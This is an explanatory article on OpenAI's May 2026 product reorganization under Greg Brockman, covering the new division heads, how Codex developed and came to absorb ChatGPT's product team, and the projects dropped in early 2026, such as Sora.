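# OpenAI's May 2026 reorganization under Greg Brockman and the projects it dropped

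## What was OpenAI selling, and who ran it, before May 2026?

OpenAI is a San Francisco artificial intelligence (AI) company best known for its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 15 May 2026 it put ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for software developers into one product organization, and made Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, the official head of product strategy. In the months before, it had closed or absorbed several smaller projects, including the video generator Sora.

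OpenAI (2026) reported a valuation of $852 billion and revenue of $2 billion a month when it announced a new round of funding on 31 March. More than 40% of that revenue came from business customers, and OpenAI expected revenue from them to match consumer revenue by the end of the year.

### The products and who paid for them

ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant. A user types a question or request, and a language model (software trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text) writes a reply. ChatGPT can also search the web, make images and read uploaded files. By OpenAI's count, it had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers in March 2026, so the great majority of users paid nothing.

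OpenAI's cheapest subscription, Go, cost $8 a month in the United States, according to its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The marketing news site PPC Land listed Plus at $20 and Pro at $200. Organizations bought Business or Enterprise plans. In early 2026, OpenAI also began testing advertisements, but only for American adults on the free and Go tiers. Within six weeks, the test was earning money at a rate of more than $100 million a year.

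OpenAI also sells the same kind of model without the chat window, through its API (application programming interface). Developers build the model into their own products, such as customer service systems, which send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. One small coding model cost $1.50 per million tokens read and $6 per million tokens written when it came out in May 2025. By March 2026 the API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

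Codex is an agent, and the difference between an agent and a chatbot matters for much of what OpenAI did in 2026. A chatbot answers questions, while an agent uses tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to carry out a task of many steps. Instead of just suggesting a recipe for a dinner party, as a chatbot might, an agent could find a grocery store, fill the cart and place the order. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial for developers, likewise counts a system as an agent only if it connects to other systems and takes action for the user. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* adds that an agent picks the tool for each step, recognizes when the job is complete, and can stop and hand control back to the user if something fails.

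In the case of Codex, the task is programming. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes how a job ran at launch, in May of that year:

- The programmer described the job in ordinary language, for instance a bug to fix or a feature to add.
- Codex started an isolated workspace on OpenAI's servers, with a copy of the project's code already in it.
- There it read and edited files and ran the project's tests, repeating the cycle as needed. This usually took between one and 30 minutes.
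- It then returned the changed code, along with logs and test results, for the programmer to check before using it.

A second version, Codex CLI, ran on the programmer's own computer. Codex came with ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and from June 2025 with Plus, rather than having its own subscription. Users opened it from a sidebar in ChatGPT. By March 2026 it had more than 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier. ChatGPT had far more, but many people used Codex for their jobs, and OpenAI wanted more revenue from workplace use.

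OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, for Mac in October 2025. Anyone on a free or paid consumer ChatGPT plan could download it. Users could ask about the page they were viewing without copying anything into a separate window, and could let the browser remember details from sites they had visited. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro and Business plans also got an "agent mode", in which ChatGPT opened tabs and clicked through websites by itself. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warned that a web page or an email can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent, and that OpenAI's safeguards would not stop every such attack.

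Sora made videos from written descriptions. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) announced its public release in December 2024 as a standalone website for paying ChatGPT subscribers. In September 2025 OpenAI released a better model, Sora 2, which could produce matching speech and sound effects, and a social app for the iPhone. People scrolled through a feed of generated clips, remixed one another's videos and inserted their own faces and voices. The app was free at first, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) said the Sora team's only plan for making money was to eventually charge for extra videos when demand exceeded the available computing power. OpenAI withdrew the product on 26 April 2026.

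### Why the products and the researchers competed for chips

The industry calls that computing power "compute," and it consists mostly of specialized chips in data centers. An AI company needs it both to make a model, which is called training, and to run the finished model each time somebody asks it for something, which is called inference. Training includes the many experiments that researchers run before they settle on a design. OpenAI used Nvidia chips for its training and for most of its inference.

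A popular free AI product is expensive to run in a way that a popular free website usually isn't. A conventional website can serve one more visitor for almost nothing, but a chatbot has to do a new computation for every reply, an agent may do a long series of them for one task, and a video generator has to produce moving pictures and sound. Chips also can't train the next model while they are serving these products.

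OpenAI's computing supply grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and revenue rose alongside it, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. (The industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is roughly enough for 750,000 American homes.) The company describes this as a flywheel in which more compute produces better models, which make better products, which bring in the revenue to buy more compute. That may well be right over several years, but in any given month OpenAI has a fixed number of chips and has to decide who gets them.

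There is good evidence that these decisions hurt. Brockman has said that serving a popular product took computing power away from research, an explanation Gizmodo mocked as an excuse. In a spring 2026 interview, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said the pain of allocating compute "goes up, not down, over time". Jan Leike, who had co-led a research team on the safety of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Leike was by then a critic of the company, but Fortune (2024) found five people familiar with the team's work who backed up his account.

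### The nonprofit and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines such intelligence as an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to help fund larger-scale research, and its move away from the nonprofit model later drew a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders. The present structure dates from 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation legally required to advance its stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares at the time, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Special voting rights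 let the Foundation appoint every member of the Group's board and replace them at any time. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit remained in control. But almost all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. A tax filing valued the Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

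### Altman, Simo and Brockman

Sam Altman, a co-founder, has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, except for a few days in November 2023, when the board fired and then reinstated him. By 2025 his job covered research, consumer products and data center construction, and he decided to hand over part of it.

He gave it to Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart and a former Facebook executive, who had sat on OpenAI's board for the previous year. Altman told the staff on 7 May 2025, a few weeks earlier than planned because the news had leaked. In the memo, which OpenAI (2025) published the same day, he named Simo "CEO of Applications". She would report to him and run the existing business and operational teams that bring OpenAI's research to the public. Altman remained chief executive of the whole company and kept direct charge of research, compute and the safety group,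 Safety Systems.

Simo's job soon expanded beyond that description. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI*, wrote that the company had essentially split in two, with Simo overseeing much of the core business while Altman concentrated on research and compute. In less than a year, she introduced advertising to ChatGPT, launched a health version of it and oversaw the purchase of TBPN, a technology news show. Her title also changed to CEO of AGI Deployment.

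Brockman was not an obvious successor to her, because he had spent most of the previous year and a half building data centers. He grew up in North Dakota, briefly attended Harvard and MIT, and dropped out in 2010 to join the online payments company Stripe, where he was the fourth employee and became the first chief technology officer. *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026) recounts that he left in 2015 to start OpenAI with Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others, and took the same title there. Altman was still running the startup incubator Y Combinator in those years, and Brockman was in effect the laboratory's chief executive. He also worked on products. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a former engineer who remembers him putting together the first version of the API over a single weekend in 2020,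 when OpenAI needed to prove that it could be a business.

In November 2023, the board fired Altman and removed Brockman as a director, and Brockman announced his resignation shortly afterwards. Altman returned within days, after pressure from investors and employees, and Brockman came back as president (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*). Brockman did not get his board seat back; Altman is the only executive on OpenAI's published list of directors.

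Brockman went on leave in August 2024. News outlets reported that he and Altman had agreed on it because his demanding style was causing tension within teams, but OpenAI told Goldman that the choice was Brockman's own and that he had always said he would return. According to a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Sutskever had already raised concerns about "alleged bullying" by Brockman in a document he sent the board before Altman's firing. OpenAI replied that the claims were untrue, that Sutskever had later signed the petition to bring Altman and Brockman back, and that an independent review had found both to be the right leaders. Former colleagues who spoke to Goldman mostly described Brockman as extraordinarily energetic and impatient, and one said that he would work around people if something was moving too slowly.

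Brockman returned as president in November 2024, as NBC Boston's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman returns after three months of leave* reported, and soon led a new group called Scaling. It brought together engineers from research and product to secure enough computing power and get the most out of it, both for training new models and for running ChatGPT. Brockman also led the company's work on Stargate, a plan that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025 to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers over four years. In October 2025 he agreed a deal with the chipmaker AMD for about six gigawatts of capacity. By then OpenAI had made commitments of roughly $1.4 trillion, against reported revenue of about $13 billion a year. Because of this work, Brockman probably knew better than most people at the company what each product cost to run.

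### The product organization in early 2026

Below Simo, OpenAI had separate teams for separate products. The Sora 2 credits list a head of Sora, Bill Peebles, along with two product leads, a chief of staff and several dozen product staff, and they list the people who prepared the model for the API separately. The products were separate for customers too. Sora had its own app and website, Atlas was a separate download, and programmers could use Codex from a terminal without opening ChatGPT.

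OpenAI had come to see this as a problem. "Users do not want disconnected tools," it wrote in its March funding announcement, where it promised a "superapp" combining ChatGPT, Codex and web browsing. It argued that a single product would be quicker to improve, and that people who used ChatGPT at home would bring it to work. Simo was overseeing the project. On 3 April, three days after the announcement, OpenAI said she was taking several weeks of medical leave and that Brockman would lead product while she was away.

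## What exactly changed on 15 May 2026?

OpenAI announced its reorganization on Friday 15 May. Brockman had already been running its products for six weeks as a stand-in for Simo, and the announcement made that role official. It also organized the product side into four divisions, but left the products themselves unchanged.

### Six weeks of cover for Simo

The interim arrangement began on 3 April with a memo from Simo to the staff. The Information first reported the memo, which reporters at Axios and Bloomberg also saw. Simo had relapsed with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that makes the heart race when a person stands up. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* reports that she told colleagues she had put off tests and new treatments throughout her time at OpenAI to avoid missing a day of work, and that she had "pushed a little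 too far".

Four people covered for her. Brockman took over the product organization. Friar, Jason Kwon (the chief strategy officer) and Denise Dresser (the chief revenue officer, who used to run the messaging company Slack) divided business and operations. Kwon also took over OpenAI's dealings with governments.

The memo also announced changes beyond covering for Simo. Brad Lightcap, the longtime chief operating officer, moved to special projects under Altman, and Dresser took on most of his old duties. One of Lightcap's main tasks was a joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's software to businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down at the same time to recover from cancer, and Gary Briggs, a former chief marketing officer at Meta, filled in. So when Brockman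 reorganized the product teams in May, several executives around him were still new to their duties.

As Axios described it, the April memo changed who ran the product teams, but not how the teams fitted together.

### What Brockman told the staff

Brockman's memo became public through Wired and The Verge, which each saw a copy and quoted from it, whereas OpenAI itself published Altman's memo about hiring Simo. Much of the other coverage of Brockman's memo retells one of these two reports.

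Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026) reproduces the central passage of Maxwell Zeff's Wired report. Brockman would lead product strategy "in addition to his work on AI infrastructure", which includes the Stargate data centers. The reorganization was part of a continuing effort to unify OpenAI's products. EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences*, which also draws on Wired, adds that ChatGPT, Codex and the API would share one product team.

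Brockman wrote that OpenAI was consolidating its product work "to execute with maximum focus toward the agentic future". "Agentic" describes AI that works as an agent. He wanted OpenAI to win both consumers and businesses this way. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"* takes the quotation from Wired.

The Verge quoted a more concrete passage, in which Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "invest in a single agentic platform" and "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all". The quotes appear in AI Nexus Daily's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026), a repost of the story's opening. AIChief's *OpenAI Reshuffles Leaders to Conquer AI Agent Race*, a rewrite of the same story, adds that he wanted to "bring agents to ChatGPT scale". Brockman was proposing to give an agent to all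 of ChatGPT's weekly users, who in March were roughly 450 times as numerous as Codex's.

The "single agentic platform" probably includes the software underneath OpenAI's products as well as a shared app. Brockman had described the plan to Big Technology that spring, before the memo. To work as an agent, a language model needs surrounding software, which engineers call a harness. The harness gives the model information, connects it to tools such as a browser, and carries out the actions the model chooses. OpenAI had built several slightly different harnesses and was replacing them with one. Brockman considered this much more important than the shared app, which he compared to the tip of an iceberg. With a single harness, engineers who improve the way an agent reads spreadsheets don't have to build the same improvement again for another product.

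AIChief and The Decoder both connect the reorganization to a possible initial public offering (IPO), which would be OpenAI's first sale of shares to the public. The reporters give this connection as background and do not quote Brockman on it.

### The four divisions

AIChief gives the fullest list of the new divisions, and The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* confirms that there were four, all under Brockman.

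| Division | Head | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | ChatGPT, Codex and the API, and the planned super app |
| Enterprise and critical industries | Nick Turley | Products for business customers |
| Consumer | Ashley Alexander | Areas such as health, commerce and personal finance |
| Core infrastructure, ads, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | Technical systems, advertising, analysis of data and efforts to gain users |

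The names are a little misleading. The general ChatGPT assistant belongs to Sottiaux's core team, which builds for consumers as well as businesses and developers. Alexander's consumer division is responsible for particular uses of it, such as questions about health or money. The Decoder's summary, in which Alexander takes over consumer products, is true but incomplete, and could suggest that she now runs ChatGPT.

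The core team was probably meant to build one product, which the enterprise and consumer divisions would adapt for particular customers. This is not explicit in the published passages of the memo, but it fits what Brockman told Big Technology. He expected OpenAI to have one shared layer of AI and to add something small on top where a field needed it, such as "a little plugin" for finance or legal work. He thought most users would not need these additions because the super app would be so broad. If he was right, Turley and Alexander would have less to build themselves than the heads of OpenAI's separate products had before, and would depend heavily on Sottiaux's team.

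How much of the business side Turley received is less clear. AIChief calls his division "Critical Enterprise Industries", which sounds like a selection of important sectors. The Next Web says his role covers both enterprise products and critical industries, and The Decoder says only that he moved to enterprise. The broader version seems more likely, since two of the three accounts support it. None of them lists the critical industries. The US government uses the similar term "critical infrastructure" for sectors such as energy, banking and health care, but OpenAI may have meant different ones.

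Raji's division combines work common to the other three. Its "core infrastructure" is probably the software and systems behind OpenAI's products, rather than the data centers, which Brockman kept. Advertising is an exception because only consumers saw the advertisements, yet OpenAI put the people selling them outside the consumer division. It was apparently treating advertising as a business of its own, alongside attracting more users.

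Turley gave up ChatGPT, the company's main product, when he took over the enterprise division. AIChief blurs this by calling him "ChatGPT head" in the same sentence that gives him the enterprise job, but The Decoder describes him as the previous head of ChatGPT, and The Next Web also has him moving to a new role. ChatGPT went to Sottiaux, who had been the engineering lead for Codex. (The Decoder calls him "Codex CEO", a title he did not have.) This may be the most telling appointment of the day, because OpenAI gave its chatbot to a leader of its coding agent rather than giving the coding agent to the people who ran the chatbot.

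### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI confirmed to Wired that Brockman would lead product strategy while keeping his infrastructure work. It also told Wired that Simo was still on medical leave, that she had worked directly with Brockman on the changes, and that it expected her to return. The Next Web reports that OpenAI told TechCrunch much the same about Simo, without saying when she would be back.

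The rest, including Brockman's wording, the four divisions and the names of their heads, comes from reporters who saw the memo. There is little reason to doubt it, because two newsrooms had the memo, the sentences they quoted are consistent, and OpenAI confirmed the main point to one of them.

OpenAI expected Simo back, but it had just officially given a large part of her job to Brockman, and nobody reported what she would be in charge of on her return. The Next Web wrote that Brockman had taken charge "permanently", which goes further than the Wired passage, where Zeff called the change "official". An official head of product could still hand some of the work back. John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, had said in April that he had no reason to doubt the medical leave was genuine, but wouldn't be surprised if she never came back. She left the company in July, as PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman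 Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported. Her departure isn't evidence that OpenAI misled anyone in May, since people on medical leave often can't predict how their recovery will go.

It is also unclear how much Brockman gained. AIChief says his role expanded to include OpenAI's "scaling" arm. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor newsletter summarizing a later article from The Verge, describes that arm as virtually every part of the commercial operation. But the group called Scaling that Brockman already led dealt with computing power, not sales. Dresser was still chief revenue officer, and AI Nexus Daily's repost notes that some of April's changes remained in force. OpenAI may have used the same word for two different things, or Brockman's authority over sales may have grown later and the newsletter may have combined the stages. The safest description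 of what he gained on 15 May is the one OpenAI confirmed, which is product strategy plus infrastructure.

The Next Web's article is useful but needs other corrections. It credits Wired with the sentence about a single agentic platform, but AI Nexus Daily and AIChief both trace it to The Verge. It calls Atlas a research tool, though Atlas is a browser. It also names Kevin Weil, instead of Peebles, as the head of Sora. Weil ran OpenAI for Science, a separate project.

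### What the announcement did not do

OpenAI reorganized on 15 May but launched no product. The Next Web found this striking because Google was about to hold its annual developer conference. Two years earlier, OpenAI had upstaged the same event by unveiling its GPT-4o model the day before it opened.

OpenAI also did not set a date for the merged app. The plan for the app predated the memo, and Brockman had told Big Technology that the complete version should arrive in pieces "over the next couple of months". Codex would come first, and OpenAI would make it easier to use for office work such as spreadsheets and documents. The Next Web described the same order in May, with ChatGPT and Atlas joining later.

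Fortune (2026) cited a 3 June story in The Information that OpenAI planned to combine Codex and ChatGPT "in the coming weeks". In July, OpenAI merged Codex into its desktop app and retired Atlas, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. For about two months after the announcement, one team was in charge of products that customers still used separately, so headlines saying that OpenAI had merged ChatGPT and Codex in May were true only of the staff.

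The Next Web also expected the merger to lead to a single subscription tier. That seems to be the outlet's own prediction, since the published quotations from the memo don't mention subscriptions or prices.

Sora was already gone by the time of the reorganization. OpenAI had announced its closure on 24 March, and Brockman had explained the decision to Big Technology before he wrote the memo. The two events are easy to confuse because many articles about the reorganization also mentioned the closure, often under the label "side quests". That phrase came from Simo, who had told staff in March that OpenAI should not let such projects distract it from its main business.

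## Who leads the product teams under Brockman?

Four people received divisions in May 2026. Thibault Sottiaux gained the most, adding ChatGPT and the API to Codex, which he already ran. Nick Turley, who had led ChatGPT since its release in November 2022, gave up the most responsibility. The changes for Ashley Alexander and Vijaye Raji fell between those two.

### Sottiaux and the first Codex

Sottiaux, whom colleagues call Tibo, spent most of his career building research infrastructure, first at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and then at OpenAI. Research infrastructure is the shared code that AI researchers use to run, evaluate and repeat experiments. This background is unusual for the head of a consumer product, but AI companies value it highly because good infrastructure lets researchers finish experiments sooner and try more ideas.

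The fullest account of his rise is *How Codex Happened* (October 2026) by Dan Shipper, chief executive of the technology publication Every. Shipper interviewed six people who had worked on Codex, including Sottiaux and Brockman, but did not interview Turley. The account is detailed but friendly. Every gets to test OpenAI's models before release, and Shipper used Codex to help report and write the piece. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 retells the article at length in *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

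Sottiaux started work on coding agents in December 2024, three months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Programming suits this approach because the model can run its code, find out within seconds whether it works, and try again. To speed up research, Sottiaux's group trained its agents on OpenAI's own code, and the company's researchers used them every day. When Shipper asked how OpenAI had decided to develop a separate line of Codex models, Sottiaux answered that nobody had decided to, and that his group had been looking for ways to make its own work faster.

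Several other teams at OpenAI were building coding agents at the same time, because OpenAI had made coding a company-wide goal in late 2024. Brockman told Shipper that the open question was where such an agent should run. The options were a terminal (the text window where programmers type commands), a code editor, or its own computer in the cloud. Some insiders found the parallel efforts chaotic and wasteful. OpenAI gradually merged them into one Codex team of engineers such as Sottiaux, researchers such as Mia Glaese, and product people such as Alexander Embiricos. Embiricos had joined when OpenAI bought his startup, Multi, and had previously worked on ChatGPT's desktop app and Atlas.

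The team chose the cloud, built its product in about seven weeks and launched it on 16 May 2025, one day short of a year before the reorganization. OpenAI's own engineers liked it. Programmers elsewhere praised it but mostly didn't adopt it, 机器之心 reports, for fairly practical reasons:

- They had to spend hours recreating their own software, permissions and settings on OpenAI's servers.
- They could not correct the agent in the middle of a task.
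- Even a follow-up question meant starting up another cloud computer.

OpenAI's engineers all worked in the same standard setup, so they had not noticed how much they were asking of everyone else. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had released a preview of its own coding agent, Claude Code, in February. It ran in the programmer's terminal, where the right files and tools were already available, and the programmer could interrupt it at any time. Sottiaux said his team had also built a terminal prototype but abandoned it after a month to concentrate on the cloud. Embiricos added that the models of the time were not capable enough.

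Sottiaux took over a Codex team whose engineering manager had left for Cursor, which makes a competing code editor. OpenAI's reported $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, another coding company, also fell through in July. Ed Bayes, a designer on the team, described Codex at the time as a backwater at OpenAI and said an ambitious designer would rather have worked on ChatGPT.

### How the team recovered

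Sottiaux moved the agent back onto the programmer's own computer. OpenAI already had a command-line version, but he had the agent rewritten in Rust, a programming language known for speed and reliability, instead of adding features to the existing version. The rewrite separated the part that reads files and runs commands from the user interface, so that the same agent could later run in a code editor, a desktop app or ChatGPT.

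Rust was an odd choice at the time because AI models were much better at writing Python and TypeScript. Sottiaux defended it on a podcast that 龙玥 summarizes in *Codex主管Tibo* for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. He said TypeScript could also have worked, but with everything in one codebase, the parts would inevitably have become entangled and made later changes harder.

Michelle Pokrass led another group, which worked on the model. OpenAI's models scored well in programming contests, but Brockman told Shipper they had never seen a messy codebase. Pokrass's team sat beside working programmers, watched where the model went wrong and turned the mistakes into training tasks. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI brought out Codex extensions for two popular code editors, and use of the extensions had grown more than tenfold by October.

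The team then built a desktop app without a code editor, so users had to ask the agent to change even a single line. Andrew Ambrosino, who worked on the app in a group of four, argued that if people could type code, they would soon expect undo, search, shortcuts and everything else in a proper editor, and that Codex would only ever be a poor one. The group took inspiration from chat apps instead. That probably made it easier to turn Codex into a tool for people who don't program, although this was not yet the aim.

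For some months the app looked like a mistake. Embiricos asked colleagues around the office every day whether it had become their main tool, and at first they all said no. One complained about having to write a prompt just to replace a sentence. In November Google released a rival product, Antigravity, with a full editor, and the team wondered whether it had made the wrong choice. Ambrosino thought the models available that month were too weak for OpenAI to release the app, however good its design.

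OpenAI released the Codex app for the Mac in the first week of February 2026. Gergely Orosz's *How Codex is built* (2026) quotes Altman calling it "the most loved internal product". Better models were probably the main change since November. In an interview with Every that month (*Transcript*), Sottiaux said that the latest Codex model beat all others on the top coding benchmarks, and that people had installed the app while watching the Super Bowl. By 6 May, Every's *OpenAI Flips the Script* (2026) judged that Codex had overtaken Claude Code in functionality, "at least for now". This is one publication's opinion, but its staff had previously preferred Claude Code for handing over whole tasks, and Shipper had told OpenAI so in person.

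### Why the coding team got ChatGPT

Brockman wanted to give every ChatGPT user an agent, and Sottiaux's team had a working one that could run inside other products. The team was already looking beyond programmers. In April it had taken over Prism, the workspace for scientists, and on 14 May, the day before the reorganization, OpenAI posted a talk by Sottiaux titled *Event Replay: Codex is for Everyone* (2026). If ChatGPT was going to become an agent, it made sense to put the team in charge, because it had spent a year and a half learning how to build one. But the team had much less experience with a product for hundreds of millions of people, many of whom only want an answer to a question.

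The merger was technically difficult because ChatGPT ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, while the rebuilt Codex ran on the user's computer. Sottiaux said on the podcast that the central problem was moving the agent to the cloud efficiently enough to include it in the $20 Plus plan. The result was ChatGPT Work, a mode of ChatGPT for longer tasks. According to 龙玥, it runs the complete Codex harness on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on OpenAI's servers.

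The idea of giving an AI its own computer in the cloud failed with programmers in 2025 and returned a year later for a general audience. It may suit that audience better, since someone who wants a report or a spreadsheet usually has no elaborate programming setup to recreate there.

Sottiaux's job kept growing after May. In August he said that ChatGPT and Codex would eventually become a single product, which OpenAI called "personal AGI", according to 新智元's *OpenAI高管：ChatGPT与Codex合体，终局是个人AGI* (2026). By October he also oversaw Dots, a new platform for personal agents, and nextbigwhat's *OpenAI’s head of ChatGPT says most Internet actions will soon be taken* (2026) called him head of ChatGPT, Turley's old title. By then Ambrosino was the project lead for Codex, according to Voorhees's *Inside OpenAI’s Codex with Andrew Ambrosino* (2026). That presumably left Sottiaux more time for his other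 work.

### Turley and the business products

Turley worked on products at Dropbox and Instacart before joining OpenAI in 2022. He led ChatGPT for three and a half years as it grew from a research demo into one of the world's most widely used products. In May he lost that role, and Brockman divided the consumer side between Sottiaux and Alexander.

Business products were where OpenAI most wanted to grow, so Turley's move there was not necessarily a demotion. He also knew ChatGPT, the main product OpenAI sold to offices. The business side had lost people as well. Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications, was among the executives who left between April and mid-July, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). None of the four division heads appears in its summary of those departures.

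Still, Turley had less control in his new position. As head of ChatGPT he could decide what the product did, but as head of enterprise he adapted a product that Sottiaux's team built, and Dresser, the chief revenue officer, was in charge of selling it. In August OpenAI replaced Dresser with Dali Rajic, the president of the security company Wiz.

Brockman wrote in an internal memo at about that time that the enterprise business had grown 32% in July, while the company's annualized revenue had grown by just over 20%. IT之家's *OpenAI首席营收官丹尼斯离职，系本周第二位出走核心高管* (2026) summarizes the Bloomberg report that gave these figures. Turley's area did well, but it is hard to know how much credit he deserves, because he had been in the job for only two months and OpenAI had released both a new model and ChatGPT Work on 9 July.

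### Alexander and the consumer division

Alexander was a vice president at Instagram before she ran OpenAI's health products, which became one part of her new division.

Alexander's promotion suggests that OpenAI saw its consumer business moving toward more specialized products. Turley's ChatGPT was a single assistant for almost any question, while Alexander's division builds a product for each subject that people repeatedly ask about, as her health team had already done. Her earlier jobs fit this fairly well. A very large number of people open Instagram out of habit, and health work, like personal finance, involves private information and answers that can do harm if they are wrong.

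She did not get responsibility for advertising, even though Instagram depends on it for revenue. She also had no direct control over ChatGPT, the assistant in which people would use her products. To change how ChatGPT handled a question about a medicine, for example, she would probably need Sottiaux's team to agree.

### Raji and the shared systems

Raji leads advertising. He founded Statsig, whose software lets a company test a change on some of its users and measure whether they behave differently, and joined OpenAI when it bought Statsig in 2025. He became chief technology officer of applications under Simo, a job that included leading engineering for ChatGPT and Codex.

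The new division suited Raji's background. Growth teams run the kind of test that Statsig was built for, and an advertising business depends on measuring what people do after they see an advertisement. tokenfeed's *OpenAI reorganizes again this time with a single agentic vision* joked that the portfolio implied "either enormous trust or an unusually large inbox". Raji gained a source of revenue and kept the technical systems, but he seems to have lost the engineering of ChatGPT and Codex to Sottiaux's division, which now built the main product on top of those systems.

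### Did Codex absorb ChatGPT?

机器之心 wrote in a subtitle that Sottiaux had swallowed ChatGPT less than a year after he took over Codex. A good deal supports this description. Sottiaux, who led the coding agent, replaced the leader of the chatbot. In July the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, whose identifier on a Mac is still "com.openai.codex". ChatGPT Work runs on the Codex harness. Sottiaux has also said that the switch between modes is temporary, and that people should eventually be able to do anything in ChatGPT that they can do in Codex, and vice versa.

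To users, the merger looked more like ChatGPT absorbing Codex. The app kept the ChatGPT name, and Codex became one panel in it, next to Chat and Work. *The Super App Gambit* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, calls the merger "a distribution play" that gave Codex access to ChatGPT's enormous audience. The Deep View similarly argues that OpenAI would have struggled to sell Codex to the general public under its own name, because people associated it with programming and found the interface intimidating. Some of the loudest objections came from experienced users, which suggests that they didn't think their favorite tool had won. Every described their "revolt" in *The Urge to Merge (ChatGPT and Codex)* (2026).

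There is also little sign that the Codex team set out to take over. In February, Shipper suggested that OpenAI was moving casual AI programming from ChatGPT to the Codex app, but Sottiaux said he didn't think so. The team was never purely a coding operation, since Embiricos had joined it after working on ChatGPT's desktop app and Atlas.

The result probably most resembles a merger in which the smaller company supplies the managers and the machinery, and the larger one supplies the name and the customers. It was still incomplete in the autumn, when Sottiaux said after OpenAI's developer conference that the company planned to combine the Chat and Work modes and build Dots into ChatGPT, according to 董静's Wallstreetcn article *“重置之神”Tibo*.

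## Which projects did OpenAI drop, and when?

OpenAI made most of its cuts in March and April 2026, before it reorganized the product teams on 15 May. In those two months it removed a checkout feature from ChatGPT, closed Sora's app and website, shelved a planned "adult mode" and broke up its science division. It kept the Atlas browser until August, but had already said in March that web browsing would become part of the super app.

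### The "side quests" meeting

On Monday 16 March, the Wall Street Journal reported that Simo had told an all-hands meeting to expect a change of strategy. Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* dates the meeting to the week before. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," Simo said, according to the Journal's report, which The Decoder summarizes in *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. She wanted the company to focus on coding tools and business customers, two areas where Anthropic was doing well. Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, were reviewing which projects to scale back, and employees would learn the results over the following weeks. OpenAI declined to comment on the report.

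The year before, OpenAI had launched or announced Sora's social app, Atlas, shopping features and a hardware device. Altman compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups". Current and former employees told the Journal that it had left the company without a clear direction and that compute often moved between teams at short notice. Reporting lines were also confusing, with the Sora team in the research department even though it ran a consumer app. This may be one reason Chen took part in the review.

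The phrase "side quests" is a poor guide to what OpenAI cut. Simo's quoted remarks don't name any projects, so journalists drew up their own lists. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* includes ChatGPT Health and the hardware device, both of which OpenAI kept. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’* lists nine projects, among them a robotics program, a jobs platform and the talk show TBPN, which OpenAI didn't buy until April. Neither list includes Prism, which lost its separate team a month after the meeting.

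OpenAI's March review brought results more quickly than an earlier attempt to narrow the company's work. In December 2025, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" and set other projects aside to improve ChatGPT, but Tech Brew observed that new launches seemed to continue at much the same pace. Prism, for example, came out in January 2026.

| Project | Launched or announced | Decision became public | What happened |
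|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | September 2025 | Early March 2026 | Closed; merchants use their own checkouts |
| Sora | December 2024 | 24 March 2026 | Closed; app and website ended on 26 April |
| Adult mode | October 2025 | About 25 March 2026 | Shelved before release |
| Prism | January 2026 | 17 April 2026 | Folded into Codex; the separate product ends on 1 January 2027 |
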